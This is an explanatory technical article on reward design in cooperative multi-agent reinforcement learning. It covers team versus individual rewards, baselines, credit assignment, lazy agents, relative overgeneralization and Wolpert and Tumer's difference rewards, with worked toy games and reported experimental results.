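# Whose reward each agent is trained on in cooperative reinforcement learning: team rewards, difference rewards, counterfactual baselines, value decomposition and team spirit

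## What does it mean for a teammate's reward to count in an agent's objective?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where each agent's actions change what the others face. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts such settings by who gets which reward. In a cooperative setting, all agents receive one common reward. In a competitive setting, the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. All other settings are mixed-motive, meaning that each agent has its own reward and the agents' interests partly overlap and partly conflict.

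A designer who puts one agent in charge of the traffic lights at each junction can reward it for shortening the queues at its own junction, for reducing congestion across the whole city, or for some mixture of the two. An agent rewarded only for its own queues may clear them by sending the cars on to jam the next junction. If an agent is rewarded for congestion across the whole city, its own switching barely affects its reward, which makes it hard to work out whose action caused an improvement (the credit-assignment problem). The choice of reward therefore affects both what the agents end up doing and how well they learn to do it.

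### Policy, reward and return

An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions. Here it is usually a neural network that takes in the agent's history $h$, which is what it has observed and done so far, and outputs a probability for each available action $a$. The policy is written $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters. An episode is one run of the task, such as one match or one rush hour. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of its original value.

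Many of the methods that follow improve the policy by the policy gradient. In the form that Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds on, it reads

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onward. The term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the chosen action more likely. The formula multiplies that direction by the return that followed. Actions that preceded high returns therefore gain probability at the expense of actions that preceded low ones. A learning algorithm cannot compute the expectation exactly, so it plays some episodes and averages. Returns vary a lot from episode to episode, and the estimate is correspondingly noisy.

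The reward enters only through $G_t$, and only while the agent is learning. Amato points out that agents do not look at rewards when they choose actions, and that a trained agent can operate in an environment that has none. After training, the designer's choice of reward affects the agent's behavior only through the policy it learned.

### Reward weights

Suppose that the environment credits each agent $j$ with an individual reward $r_j$, the part of the reward that belongs to that agent before any sharing. The objective of agent $i$ can then take the general form

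$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_j w_{ij}\, r_{j,t}\Big]$$

The reward weight $w_{ij}$ is how much agent $j$'s reward counts in agent $i$'s objective. If $w_{ii} = 1$ and every other weight is 0, agent $i$ is selfish. If all the weights are equal, agent $i$ maximizes the team reward, one number for the whole team's result. The equal weights can be 1, which gives the sum of the agents' rewards, or $1/n$ for a team of $n$, which gives the average. The same policies are best either way, because multiplying an objective by a positive constant doesn't change how it ranks policies.

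Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, train groups of up to nine language-model agents close to the full-team end. They sum the undiscounted rewards of all the agents in a group over the whole episode and train every agent on the total. Other researchers have tuned the weights with a single parameter. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied pairs and weighted each agent's own reward by $1-\alpha$ and its partner's by $\alpha$. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each agent keep a share $s$ of its reward and split the rest equally among the others. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control*, weighted each junction's reward by its distance from the agent,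 counted in road links. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, instead wrote the weights as a matrix $T$ and drew a new one at random for every episode, so an agent might count a given partner heavily in one episode and not at all in the next.

| Source | Weight on own reward | Weight on another agent's reward | Selfish case | Full-team case |
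|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peysakhovich and Lerer | $1-\alpha$ | $\alpha$ | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ |
| Willis and colleagues | $s$ | $(1-s)/(n-1)$ | $s = 1$ | $s = 1/n$ |
| Chu and colleagues | 1 | $\alpha^d$ | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
| Baker | $T_{ii}$ | $T_{ij}$ (each row sums to 1) | $T$ is the identity matrix | equal entries across the team |

Not every team reward breaks up into individual rewards. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) train groups of language-model agents and count a group as successful if at least one member reaches the right answer, so the team reward depends on the best member rather than on a sum. They rejected a sum because it would make a larger team worth more just for being larger, and an average because it would reward each agent for being right itself. When the environment supplies only one number for the team, the designer starts from the full-team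 case and has to construct anything more individual.

### The take/assist game

A game in which two agents each make one move can show what the weights do. Agent A chooses "take" or "assist", agent B chooses "ready" or "idle", and neither sees the other's choice before moving. In football terms, A can shoot or pass, and B may or may not be in position.

| | B is ready | B is idle |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes** | A 3, B 0 (team 3) | A 3, B 0 (team 3) |
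| **A assists** | A 1, B 4 (team 5) | A 1, B 0 (team 1) |

If A is selfish, it always takes, because taking gives it a reward of 3 and assisting gives it 1. The team does best when A assists and B is ready, for a total of 5. When B is idle, taking is also better for the team, with a total of 3 rather than 1. Full-team training should therefore produce an agent that assists only when B is likely enough to be ready.

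Let A's own reward have weight 1 and B's have weight $w$, and let B be ready with probability $p$. Taking is worth 3 to A and assisting is worth $1 + 4wp$, so A does better to assist when $wp$ exceeds one half. At $w = 1$, A assists when B is ready more than half the time, which is exactly when assisting is better for the team. At $w = 0.6$, the threshold rises to about 83 percent, so when $p$ is between 50 and 83 percent, A takes even though the team would do better if it assisted. In the notation of Willis and colleagues, if A is sure that B is ready, it will assist as long as it keeps less than two thirds of its own reward.

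The weights can also favor the teammate too much. If A's objective ignores its own reward and counts B's in full, A will assist whenever B has any chance of being ready. If that chance is one in ten, the team averages 1.4 instead of the 3 it could have had. For this reason, Peysakhovich and Lerer kept $\alpha$ at 0.5 or below in their experiments, a range in which an agent gives up some of its own reward only when the total rises.

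Even correct weights do not guarantee that learning reaches the reward of 5. Suppose that early in training A nearly always takes, B is nearly always idle, and both learn from the team reward. A's updates then favor taking, since assisting an idle partner loses the team 2. B's choice matters only on the rare occasions when A assists, so B's updates push it only weakly toward being ready, and A's updates make those occasions rarer. Amato reports a consistent result from Peshkin and colleagues (2000). When all agents follow their own policy gradients on the shared team reward, at the same time and on the same data, the combined effect equals gradient ascent on the joint policy, which is guaranteed only to converge to a local optimum. A taking while B is idle can be such a local optimum.

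### Changing the weights, and subtracting what the agent cannot affect

A designer can alter the number that multiplies $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ by changing the reward weights or by subtracting a baseline, a quantity that does not depend on the agent's action. Changing the reward weights changes $J_i$, and therefore the behavior that training favors. Subtracting a baseline changes the noise in the update but not its expected value.

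The proof, which *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out in one line, is short. For a baseline $b$ that is the same whichever action the agent picks, the expected contribution to the gradient is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\; b\; \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = b \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The action probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some lowers the others by the same total amount. The changes therefore sum to zero, even when they are all multiplied by the same constant.

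The take/assist game gives a numerical example of both operations. Suppose B is always ready and A's policy has a single parameter, with higher values making "assist" more likely. If A starts at even odds, the slope of the log-probability is $+0.5$ after an assist and $-0.5$ after a take. Each update is that slope times the training signal.

| Training signal for A | Update after "take" | Update after "assist" | Average update |
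|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward (3 or 5) | −1.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Team reward minus 4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| A's individual reward (3 or 1) | −1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| A's individual reward minus 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Trained on the raw team reward, A moves toward assisting on average, but some updates go the wrong way. When A takes, the reward of 3 is positive, so the update makes taking more likely. Subtracting a baseline of 4 from the reward keeps the average update the same but removes these wrong updates. Training A on its individual reward instead reverses the average update, so A moves toward taking, and no baseline can change that.

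The operations differ in whether the agent's action can alter the term that the designer subtracts. Subtracting B's reward from the team reward leaves 5 − 4 = 1 after an assist and 3 − 0 = 3 after a take, which are A's own rewards. B's reward depends on what A did, so subtracting it sets B's weight in A's objective to zero.

In practice, small violations of the rule can have little effect. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) states that, for language models, the baseline may be random and may depend on the prompt, but given the prompt it must be independent of the sampled answer. A common choice, the average reward over a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, slightly breaks this condition because the average includes each answer's own reward. The resulting gradient estimate differs from that of a strictly valid baseline only by the constant factor $(G-1)/G$,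 which is equivalent to a slightly smaller learning rate.

The more common baseline in games and robotics is a critic, a second network that estimates future return and is used only during training. Subtracting its estimate from the return gives roughly how much better or worse things went than expected, called the advantage.

A baseline cannot remove the noise that teammates' actions add to an agent's gradient estimate. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) splits the variance of that estimate into parts from the state of the environment, the other agents' actions and the agent's own action, and finds that a baseline affects only the last. Suppose B is now ready half the time, and A is trained on the team reward minus a baseline of 4 when B is ready and 2 when B is idle. This is a legitimate baseline because A cannot influence B's readiness. The update is $+0.5$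 when B is ready and $-0.5$ when B is idle, whichever action A chooses. The average is zero, as it should be, because taking and assisting are both worth 3 to the team at these odds. A's own randomness no longer adds any noise, but B's still does, and only more episodes will average it away.

### The parallel with the discount factor

The weight on teammates' rewards works like a discount factor applied across agents instead of time. With $\gamma = 0$, an agent's objective includes only rewards from the present step, and with zero weight on teammates, it includes only the agent's own rewards. Raising either number gives more weight to the rewards it discounts. Chu and colleagues made the same comparison when they called their $\alpha$ a spatial discount factor. They set $\alpha$ to 0.75 and $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reward two junctions away and ten steps later counted for about 51 percent of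 its undiscounted value.

Designers lower the weights on teammates' rewards for much the same reason that they discount future rewards. Chu and colleagues lowered the weights because a critic that sees only its own neighborhood struggles to predict the return of a whole city. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) explains that heavy discounting of future rewards reduces the variance of the gradient estimate but biases it, while a baseline reduces variance without adding bias. Lower weights on teammates involve a similar tradeoff. They can make the training signal much less noisy, because the agent no longer learns from results it hardly influenced, but the agent is then trained on something other than the team's result. A designer who wants the team to succeed but lowers the weights to make learning easier is accepting bias in exchange for less noise,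 as is one who sets $\gamma$ to 0.9 for a task that lasts a thousand steps.

### Shared parameters and centralized training

Parameter sharing and centralized training with decentralized execution are common in cooperative training, but neither determines whose reward counts in an agent's objective. In parameter sharing, all agents run the same network, and data from each of them updates it. The agents still behave differently because each has its own history, and designers often give the network an agent number as well. In centralized training with decentralized execution, the algorithm may use information during training that no single agent will have later, such as the full state or the other agents' actions. Training typically happens in a simulator, and this extra information most often goes to the critic. Afterward, each agent acts on its own history alone. Amato remarks that nobody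 has formally defined centralized training with decentralized execution, and uses the term broadly enough to include parameter sharing.

Neither a central critic nor parameter sharing determines how much a teammate's reward counts. A central critic can estimate a selfish return as readily as a team return, and agents that share a network can still be trained on separate rewards. Suppose A and B share parameters. The gradient of their summed rewards with respect to those parameters contains four products, each agent's reward times the log-probability gradient of each agent's action. Training each agent on its own reward keeps only the products that pair an agent's reward with its own action. It drops the other two, including B's reward with A's action. In the take/assist game, that product would have credited A's assist with the 4 that B earns from it.

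Jha and colleagues measured how much that omission can hurt performance. They ran four copies of one small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and gave each copy a private number between 1 and 99. The group succeeded if any member submitted the complete sorted list, so the members had to send one another their numbers. Groups trained on the team reward succeeded on 93 percent of held-out problems. When each copy was rewarded only for its own correct list, with the same shared network and messaging tools, success was 13 percent. During that training, more and more agents read their teammates' messages before sending anything, and many ended up never sending their number, since doing so helped only the others.

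In a second task, agents searched a branching maze for an exit that any one of them could find alone. Training on individual reward did about as well there as training on team reward. A message about a dead end helped a teammate, and the sender benefited from the messages it got back, so an agent's own reward already favored a good search. The experiments cover two tasks and small models, with one training run per condition, so the exact percentages may not replicate. But the gap on the number task is far too large to be evaluation noise, and the groups differed only in whose reward each copy learned from.

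## What happens when every agent is trained on the same team reward?

Giving every agent the team reward is often the easiest choice. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a designer may struggle to define a reward for each agent even when defining a single score for the whole group is trivial. For example, a football team's goals are easy to count, but few people would agree on how much credit the left back deserves for each one.

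With full sharing, all the reward weights are equal, so every agent has the same objective and none can gain by hurting the team. A traffic-light agent trained this way gains nothing by pushing its queue onto the next junction. The team's best combination of policies is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by changing its policy alone.

The guarantee covers what the agents are trained to achieve, but not how much experience they need to learn it or whether they end up at the best stable combination rather than a worse one.

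### How many attempts it takes to find out who earned the reward

Du and colleagues explain that training every agent on one shared reward creates the credit-assignment problem, because that reward does not distinguish one agent's useful action from a teammate's unhelpful one.

A small calculation shows how quickly this gets worse with team size. Suppose each of $n$ agents has two actions, one of which adds 1 to the team reward while the other subtracts 1, and all of them choose at random. One agent tries each of its actions in half of $N$ attempts and compares the average team rewards. The true gap between its actions is 2. Each of the other $n-1$ agents adds a variance of 1 to every team reward, so each average has a variance of $2(n-1)/N$, and the standard error of the difference is

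$$\sqrt{\frac{4(n-1)}{N}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{N}}$$

The agent needs $N = 16(n-1)$ attempts to reduce the standard error to 0.5, a quarter of the true gap. That is 64 attempts in a team of 5 and 1,600 in a team of 101. An agent that saw its own contribution would need two attempts, one of each action, in a team of any size. Dividing the team reward by $n$ doesn't help, because the gap and the noise shrink by the same factor.

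All the agents can learn from the same 1,600 attempts, so the number needed is not multiplied by 101 again. The noise also falls as the teammates choose more consistently. If each teammate picks its better action 90 percent of the time, it adds a variance of 0.36 instead of 1, and 576 attempts are enough. But while the teammates are still improving, an agent that tried one action mostly early and the other mostly late would be comparing its teammates' skill at two different times.

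Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved in 2005 that no algorithm can escape this growth if it learns from the team reward alone. In their game, each agent has one right action, worth 1, and one wrong action, worth 0, and the team reward is the average. With $n$ agents, a trial can return only $n+1$ different values. After $m$ trials, an algorithm can have seen at most $(n+1)^m$ different records, so there are at most that many policies it could settle on, while the right actions can fall in $2^n$ different ways. To be sure of coming within 5 percent of the best result, it needs at least

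$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n + \ln(1/4)}{\ln(n+1)}$$

trials, which is roughly linear in $n$. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial per day, Bagnell and Ng speak of something on the order of 100,000 days. The formula itself gives a much lower floor of about 2,800 days, which is still more than seven years.

Bagnell and Ng showed that if the algorithm also sees each agent's own reward, the number of trials needs to grow only with the logarithm of $n$. This holds when each agent directly influences only a few neighbors and exploration reaches every local situation often enough. All agents then learn at the same time, and a larger team needs extra trials only because it has more agents whose results might be misleading by chance. Bagnell and Ng also simulated a network of computers in which a failing machine makes its neighbors more likely to fail. A basic policy-gradient learner improved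 much faster on local rewards than on the global one, although local rewards were not guaranteed to lead it to the best cooperative solution.

With enough compute, a designer can average the noise away. Zarov and colleagues did this with their language-model groups, without estimating any one agent's contribution to episodes that lasted up to five hours. Each update drew on 200 groups of 16 attempts at first and on as many as 900 groups later. Over 200 updates, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent. The agents also learned to divide the work. In software-building tasks, the share of hires given a lead role rose from about 1 to 11 percent, and the share of attempts that included a peer review rose from 40 to 67 percent. The result shows that a shared signal can be enough, but not how it compares with separate credit for each agent, which Zarov and colleagues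 did not test. The developers of Kimi K2.5 say they judged the risk too high, because of ambiguous credit and instability, and trained only the agent that hands out the work.

### Lazy agents and free-riding

Besides slowing learning, a shared reward can teach an agent to do nothing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, called this the lazy agent problem and explained it with a two-player football team that is rewarded for goals. Suppose one player becomes a better scorer than the other. When the weaker player shoots, the result is worse on average, so that player learns to stop shooting.

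Suppose the stronger player scores on 30 percent of its shots and the weaker on 10 percent, and each shot by the weaker player takes a chance away from the stronger. Each of those shots lowers the team's expected score by 0.2 goals, so training the weaker player not to shoot is correct at the players' current skill levels. But a player that never shoots never gets better at shooting, so training never shows how well the team could have done with two scorers.

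Sunehag and colleagues trained a single network to choose the actions of both agents, and it learned inefficient policies in which only one agent was active. The same problem appeared with separate networks in a game about carrying objects through a narrow corridor, even under a method that divides the team's value among the agents. Giving both agents copies of the same network fixed the problem in that game. It is hard for one copy of a policy to work while the other idles, unless something in their input distinguishes them.

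Agents that learn separately from the team reward have a related problem, which Sunehag and colleagues called spurious rewards. In the carrying game, the team earns 3 points for a pickup and 5 for a delivery, and each agent sees only four squares ahead and two to either side. An agent standing in front of a wall receives 5 points when a teammate it can't see makes a delivery, and its next update makes it more likely to stand in front of walls.

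Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020), in *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, describe this problem as free-riding among internet routers. Each router decides how to split its traffic over several paths, and the team reward depends on the most heavily loaded link in the network. Lazy routers often receive more reward than they contributed, so they have little incentive to change. Diligent routers receive low rewards after good decisions because the lazy ones have worsened the whole network's performance, so they cannot learn which decisions were good.

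This differs from free-riding in economics, where people who shirk save themselves some effort. A router trained on the team reward gains nothing by routing badly, because a better split would raise its own reward as much as everyone else's. Its laziness is a failure to learn, which more experience or a clearer signal could in principle fix. An agent gains by shirking only if working brings a penalty that its teammates don't share, and under full sharing they share the penalties too. Jha and colleagues, for example, cut a successful team's reward by up to a quarter, depending on how much of its total text allowance the team used, so a long-winded agent lowers its teammates' rewards as much as its own. An agent that keeps quiet under this rule because it has nothing to add is doing what is best for the team. Inactivity alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent is lazy, and one also has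 to ask whether the team would do better if the agent did more.

Lazy agents have also appeared among language models. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a pair of agents that take turns solving math problems, one planning and the other carrying out the steps, with a single reward for the final answer. After training, the second agent often wrote blanks or copied the planner's message. The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to its message and checking how much the next message changed. Both agents had influence before training, but afterward the planner had far more. Accuracy on a set of 500 problems went from 75.0 percent before training to 74.4 percent after it, a difference of three problems, so the evidence for laziness comes from the messages and the influence measure rather than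 the score.

The shared reward was only partly to blame for the laziness. The training formula also divided each update by the number of turns in the conversation, so for the same final reward, each turn in a two-turn conversation got twice the weight of a turn in a four-turn one. This favored laziness because conversations with a lazy agent tend to be short. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it. Instructing the agents not to give trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6 percent, and Zhang and colleagues' full set of remedies, which includes credit for each step's influence, raised it to 78.4 percent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, still lists free-riding under a shared reward as an open problem. It also reports that the coordinating agent often sends most of the work to a single helper.

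### Agreeing on the goal without coordinating

Agents trained on the team reward can also settle on a worse outcome when noise isn't the problem. In the take/assist game, suppose B is ready 30 percent of the time. An assist is then worth $1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$ to the team on average, and taking is worth 3. A learns to take, so the team gets 3 when it could get 5 if A assisted and B were ready. A's estimates are correct, and more attempts would only make them more precise. The agents have no conflict of interest either, since they always receive the same reward.

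B's own learning can still rescue the team if B becomes reliable before A stops assisting. If A assists with probability $q$ and B is ready with probability $p$, the team's expected reward is

$$3 + q\,(4p - 2)$$

The slope is $4p-2$ for A and $4q$ for B. If both follow their slopes at the same speed, the team reaches 5 only when $p$ and $q$ add up to more than one half at the start. If B starts at 30 percent and A starts by assisting half the time, the team gets there. If A instead starts by assisting only 10 percent of the time, it has stopped assisting by the time B reaches about 33 percent. B's slope is then zero, so neither agent changes further.

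Researchers call this trap relative overgeneralization. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) defines it as agents settling on a worse Nash equilibrium because each agent's part in it does better when the others act arbitrarily. Taking earns a reward of 3 whatever B does, while assisting is rewarded only with a particular partner. The paper also shows analytically that the trap keeps policy-gradient methods from coordinating better in games with continuous actions. Sunehag and colleagues cite a similar failure from 1998, in which Claus and Boutilier's separately learning agents could not tell a teammate's exploration from randomness in the environment and failed at a game with only three actions each.

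The idea comes from evolutionary computation. Wiegand (2003), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, studied algorithms that evolve the parts of a solution in separate populations and score each part by how well it works with partners from the other populations. These algorithms tended to settle on broad, mediocre peaks and miss narrow, higher ones. Wiegand argued that this would happen even with infinite populations, perfect information and no noise. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* credits Wiegand with the name and attributes the effect largely to scoring by average, which favored candidates that did reasonably well with the average partner.

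One remedy is to score a part by its best result with several partners instead of its average. Wiegand compared the two methods on two versions of a test problem, and scoring by the best result was clearly better on the harder version and made no difference on the easier one. In the take/assist game, if A remembered only the best outcome of each action, it would compare 5 for assisting with 3 for taking, and assist. But the best outcome may be luck, and if B never became more reliable, A would keep assisting for an average reward of 2.2.

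### Team reward against individual reward in the same task

Several experiments have changed only the reward. *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026) used StarCraft battles of five units against five, and rewarded each agent either in proportion to the damage it did or with the team average. After four million training steps, agents with individual rewards won 48 percent of their test battles and agents with team rewards won 39 percent. That gap could easily be chance, since there were only three training runs per condition and the standard deviation with individual rewards was 18 points. When agents could not see their own unit's type, the figures were 39 and 24 percent with much less spread, which is better evidence of a real difference. Agents with individual rewards also differed more from one another in the actions they chose, though the team-reward runs varied a good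 deal. In a second game with 48 agents, the best policy trained on individual rewards collected 74 percent of what hand-written agents earned, against 58 percent for the best trained on team rewards, but both won 84 percent of their games.

*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) also found that individual rewards worked better than a shared one, and attributed the gap to unclear credit as the number of drones grows. The gap narrowed when tasks were plentiful and any drone could easily earn a reward.

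Mao and colleagues compared team and individual rewards in packet routing, where a router's individual reward depended only on the links attached to it. Over ten runs on each of three networks, training converged in 50, 40 and 30 percent of runs with individual rewards and in 30, 30 and 10 percent with the team reward. Ten runs is few, and in the simplest network the team reward produced a slightly lower peak load (0.77 against 0.80). When training with individual rewards failed, the most or least loaded link was usually one not attached to the router, so the router's reward did not cover it. Mao and colleagues got better results by mixing the two rewards.

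In these tasks, an agent that does well for itself mostly helps the team too. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested nine games in which an agent's own gain often doesn't help the team. In one, apples grow back only if enough others are left nearby, so once an agent picks the last apple in a patch, no more grow there for anyone. In another, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river. Training on the team reward gave a higher total reward than training on individual rewards in all nine games, usually by a wide margin.

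| Source | Task and measure | Individual reward | Team reward | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Routing, runs that converged | 50, 40, 30% | 30, 30, 10% | Individual: imbalanced distant links |
| *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* | StarCraft, wins with unit type visible | 48% | 39% | Individual: more varied actions |
| *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* | StarCraft, wins with unit type hidden | 39% | 24% | Individual: more varied actions |
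| Guo and colleagues | Open orchard, total return | 67 | 420 | Apples left on the map: 0.9 against 23.7 |
| Guo and colleagues | River cleaning, total return | 0 | 970 | River tiles cleaned: 9 against 110 |
| Guo and colleagues | Giving tokens that gain value, total return | 105 | 505 | Tokens received as gifts: 0.03 against 28 |

The individual rewards in the lower rows gave no credit for the action that the team needed, so agents trained on them stripped the orchard and left the river dirty. The team reward was a noisier signal, but it did better because it measured the right objective. In the StarCraft battles, by contrast, winning mostly requires damaging the enemy, so an agent loses little by ignoring its teammates' rewards and gains a clearer signal.

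In the river game, Guo and colleagues' agents scored 970 when trained on the full team reward. They scored higher when each agent's reward gave somewhat more weight to its own apples than to its teammates', probably because the reward was then less noisy and each agent could tell more easily which of its actions had earned it.

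## What does a difference reward remove, and does the agent still work for the team?

The team reward gives each agent the right goal but a noisy signal, while an individual reward is clearer but can lead the agent away from what the team needs. In the late 1990s, David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center looked for rewards that avoid both problems. They developed what researchers now call the difference reward, which is the team reward minus what the team would have received had the agent done something else.

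### A single joint decision

Let $z_i$ be agent $i$'s action, $z_{-i}$ the actions of all its teammates, and $G$ the team reward. The designer picks a default action $c_i$ for the agent. Its difference reward is

$$D_i(z) = G(z_i, z_{-i}) - G(c_i, z_{-i})$$

Now compare two actions $a$ and $b$ that the agent could take while its teammates do the same thing:

$$D_i(a, z_{-i}) - D_i(b, z_{-i}) = \big[G(a, z_{-i}) - G(c_i, z_{-i})\big] - \big[G(b, z_{-i}) - G(c_i, z_{-i})\big] = G(a, z_{-i}) - G(b, z_{-i})$$

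The subtracted default term doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so it cancels when we compare two of the agent's actions. Whatever the default, the difference reward ranks the agent's actions as the team reward does, and by the same margins. The term acts as a baseline, so it leaves the expected update unchanged. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) builds a training method on this equivalence. The cancellation proof covers one joint decision. In a task with many steps, an agent's action can also change what its teammates face later, and the cancellation may then fail.

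In the take/assist game, let "take" be A's default.

| | Team reward, B ready | Team reward, B idle | A's difference reward, B ready | A's difference reward, B idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A takes** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **A assists** | 5 | 1 | +2 | −2 |

If B is ready 80 percent of the time, A's difference reward averages $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2$ for assisting and 0 for taking. The team reward averages 4.2 for assisting and 3 for taking, so assisting is ahead by 1.2 under both rewards.

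The benefit is clear in larger teams. In the game where each of 101 agents adds 1 to the team reward or subtracts 1 from it, an agent learning from the team reward needed 1,600 attempts to tell its two actions apart. An agent learning from a difference reward, with the worse action as the default, needs only two. It gets 2 for the better action and 0 for the worse one whatever its teammates do, because their 100 contributions appear in both terms of the difference and cancel.

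In the take/assist game, by contrast, the subtraction removes no noise. Taking is worth 3 to the team whatever B does, so A's difference reward is the team reward minus 3, and the reward for assisting still varies as much with B's unreliability. A difference reward removes what the teammates would have contributed anyway, but not the effect a teammate has on the value of the agent's own action.

A difference reward also doesn't free the team from the trap in which A always takes and B is always idle, because it leaves the differences in team reward between each agent's actions unchanged. The same problem arises in any task that needs several agents at once. If a crate takes three robots to lift, one robot trying alone gets a difference reward of zero, because the team reward is the same without it. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi,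 2026) describes D++, a 2016 variant that handles such tasks by adding imagined copies of the agent and measuring how the team's score changes.

### Factored and learnable rewards

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, named the two properties that a good reward for a team member should have. Rewards $g_i$ are factored if, for every agent $i$ and every pair of situations $z$ and $z'$ that differ only in what agent $i$ does,

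$$g_i(z) \ge g_i(z') \iff G(z) \ge G(z')$$

An agent with a factored reward can't increase that reward by changing its own behavior in a way that lowers the team reward. The team reward is trivially factored, and so is any difference reward for a single decision, by the two-line proof.

The definition covers only one agent changing its action at a time. If every agent has a factored reward and has found its best action given what the others do, no single agent can raise the team reward. Two agents changing together still might, as Tumer and Wolpert acknowledge in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. This is the case when A takes while B is idle.

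Learnability measures how strongly an agent's reward responds to its own actions compared with everyone else's. Wolpert and colleagues first defined it as a ratio of two gradients:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{z_i}\, g_i \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{z_{-i}}\, g_i \rVert}$$

The numerator is how fast the reward changes with the agent's own behavior, and the denominator is how fast it changes with its teammates' behavior. Tumer and Wolpert's later version is closer to what a learner experiences. Simplified, it is the gap between the average rewards of two actions, divided by the typical spread of the reward when the agent repeats one action. In the game with 101 agents, the team reward has a gap of 2 and a spread of 10, so its learnability is 0.2. The difference reward has the same gap and no spread, so its learnability is infinite. This is a special case that arises because the agents' contributions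 add up. Tumer and Wolpert report that in general the rewards cannot be both factored and infinitely learnable for every agent.

*Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) compares agents' rewards to employees' pay. Stock options are a factored reward, since what is good for the company is good for the employee who holds them. They work better in small companies than in large ones, where employees have a hard time seeing how their own work affects the share price.

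### The bar experiment

In 1994 the economist W. B. Arthur described a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't too crowded. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer turned it into a test of reward rules. Each week, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights. A night with $y$ visitors adds $y\,e^{-y/6}$ to the team reward. This contribution peaks at about 2.2 with six visitors and drops to 0.44 with 24, the number each night would get if the agents spread out evenly. Six visitors on every night would take only 42 agents, a quarter of the total. The team reward is therefore highest when six agents go on each of six nights and the other 132 all go on the seventh, which then adds almost nothing.

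Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for each of the seven nights. After each week, it moved the estimate for the night it had picked toward the reward it received. It favored nights with high estimates and chose less randomly over time. Wolpert and colleagues compared three rules for that reward. The first gave each agent the whole team reward. The second split each night's reward equally among the agents who attended. The third was the difference reward, with "attends no night" as the default. They called it the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film, because it compares the world with one in which the agent never existed.

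The experiment had two settings. In one, all seven nights counted equally. In the other, only one night counted, so the best outcome was for six agents to attend it and 162 to go on some other night. The convergence figures come from averages over 50 runs, and the last column comes from a typical run.

| Reward rule | Weeks to converge, one night counts | Weeks to converge, all nights count | Team reward in week 2,000, all nights count |
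|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | about 250 | under 220 | 13.05 |
| Team reward | 1,250 | 6,500 | 6.01 |
| Equal division of each night | did not reach the optimum | did not reach the optimum | 3.25 |

The agents trained on the team reward eventually reached the best arrangement, but they took 5 times as long as those trained on the difference reward in one setting and more than 30 times as long in the other. The 6.01 in the last column was measured before they got there. Under equal division, the team's results were poor and got worse with time. The gap between the team reward and the difference reward also depended on team size. The team reward worked well with few agents, but less and less well as Wolpert and colleagues added more.

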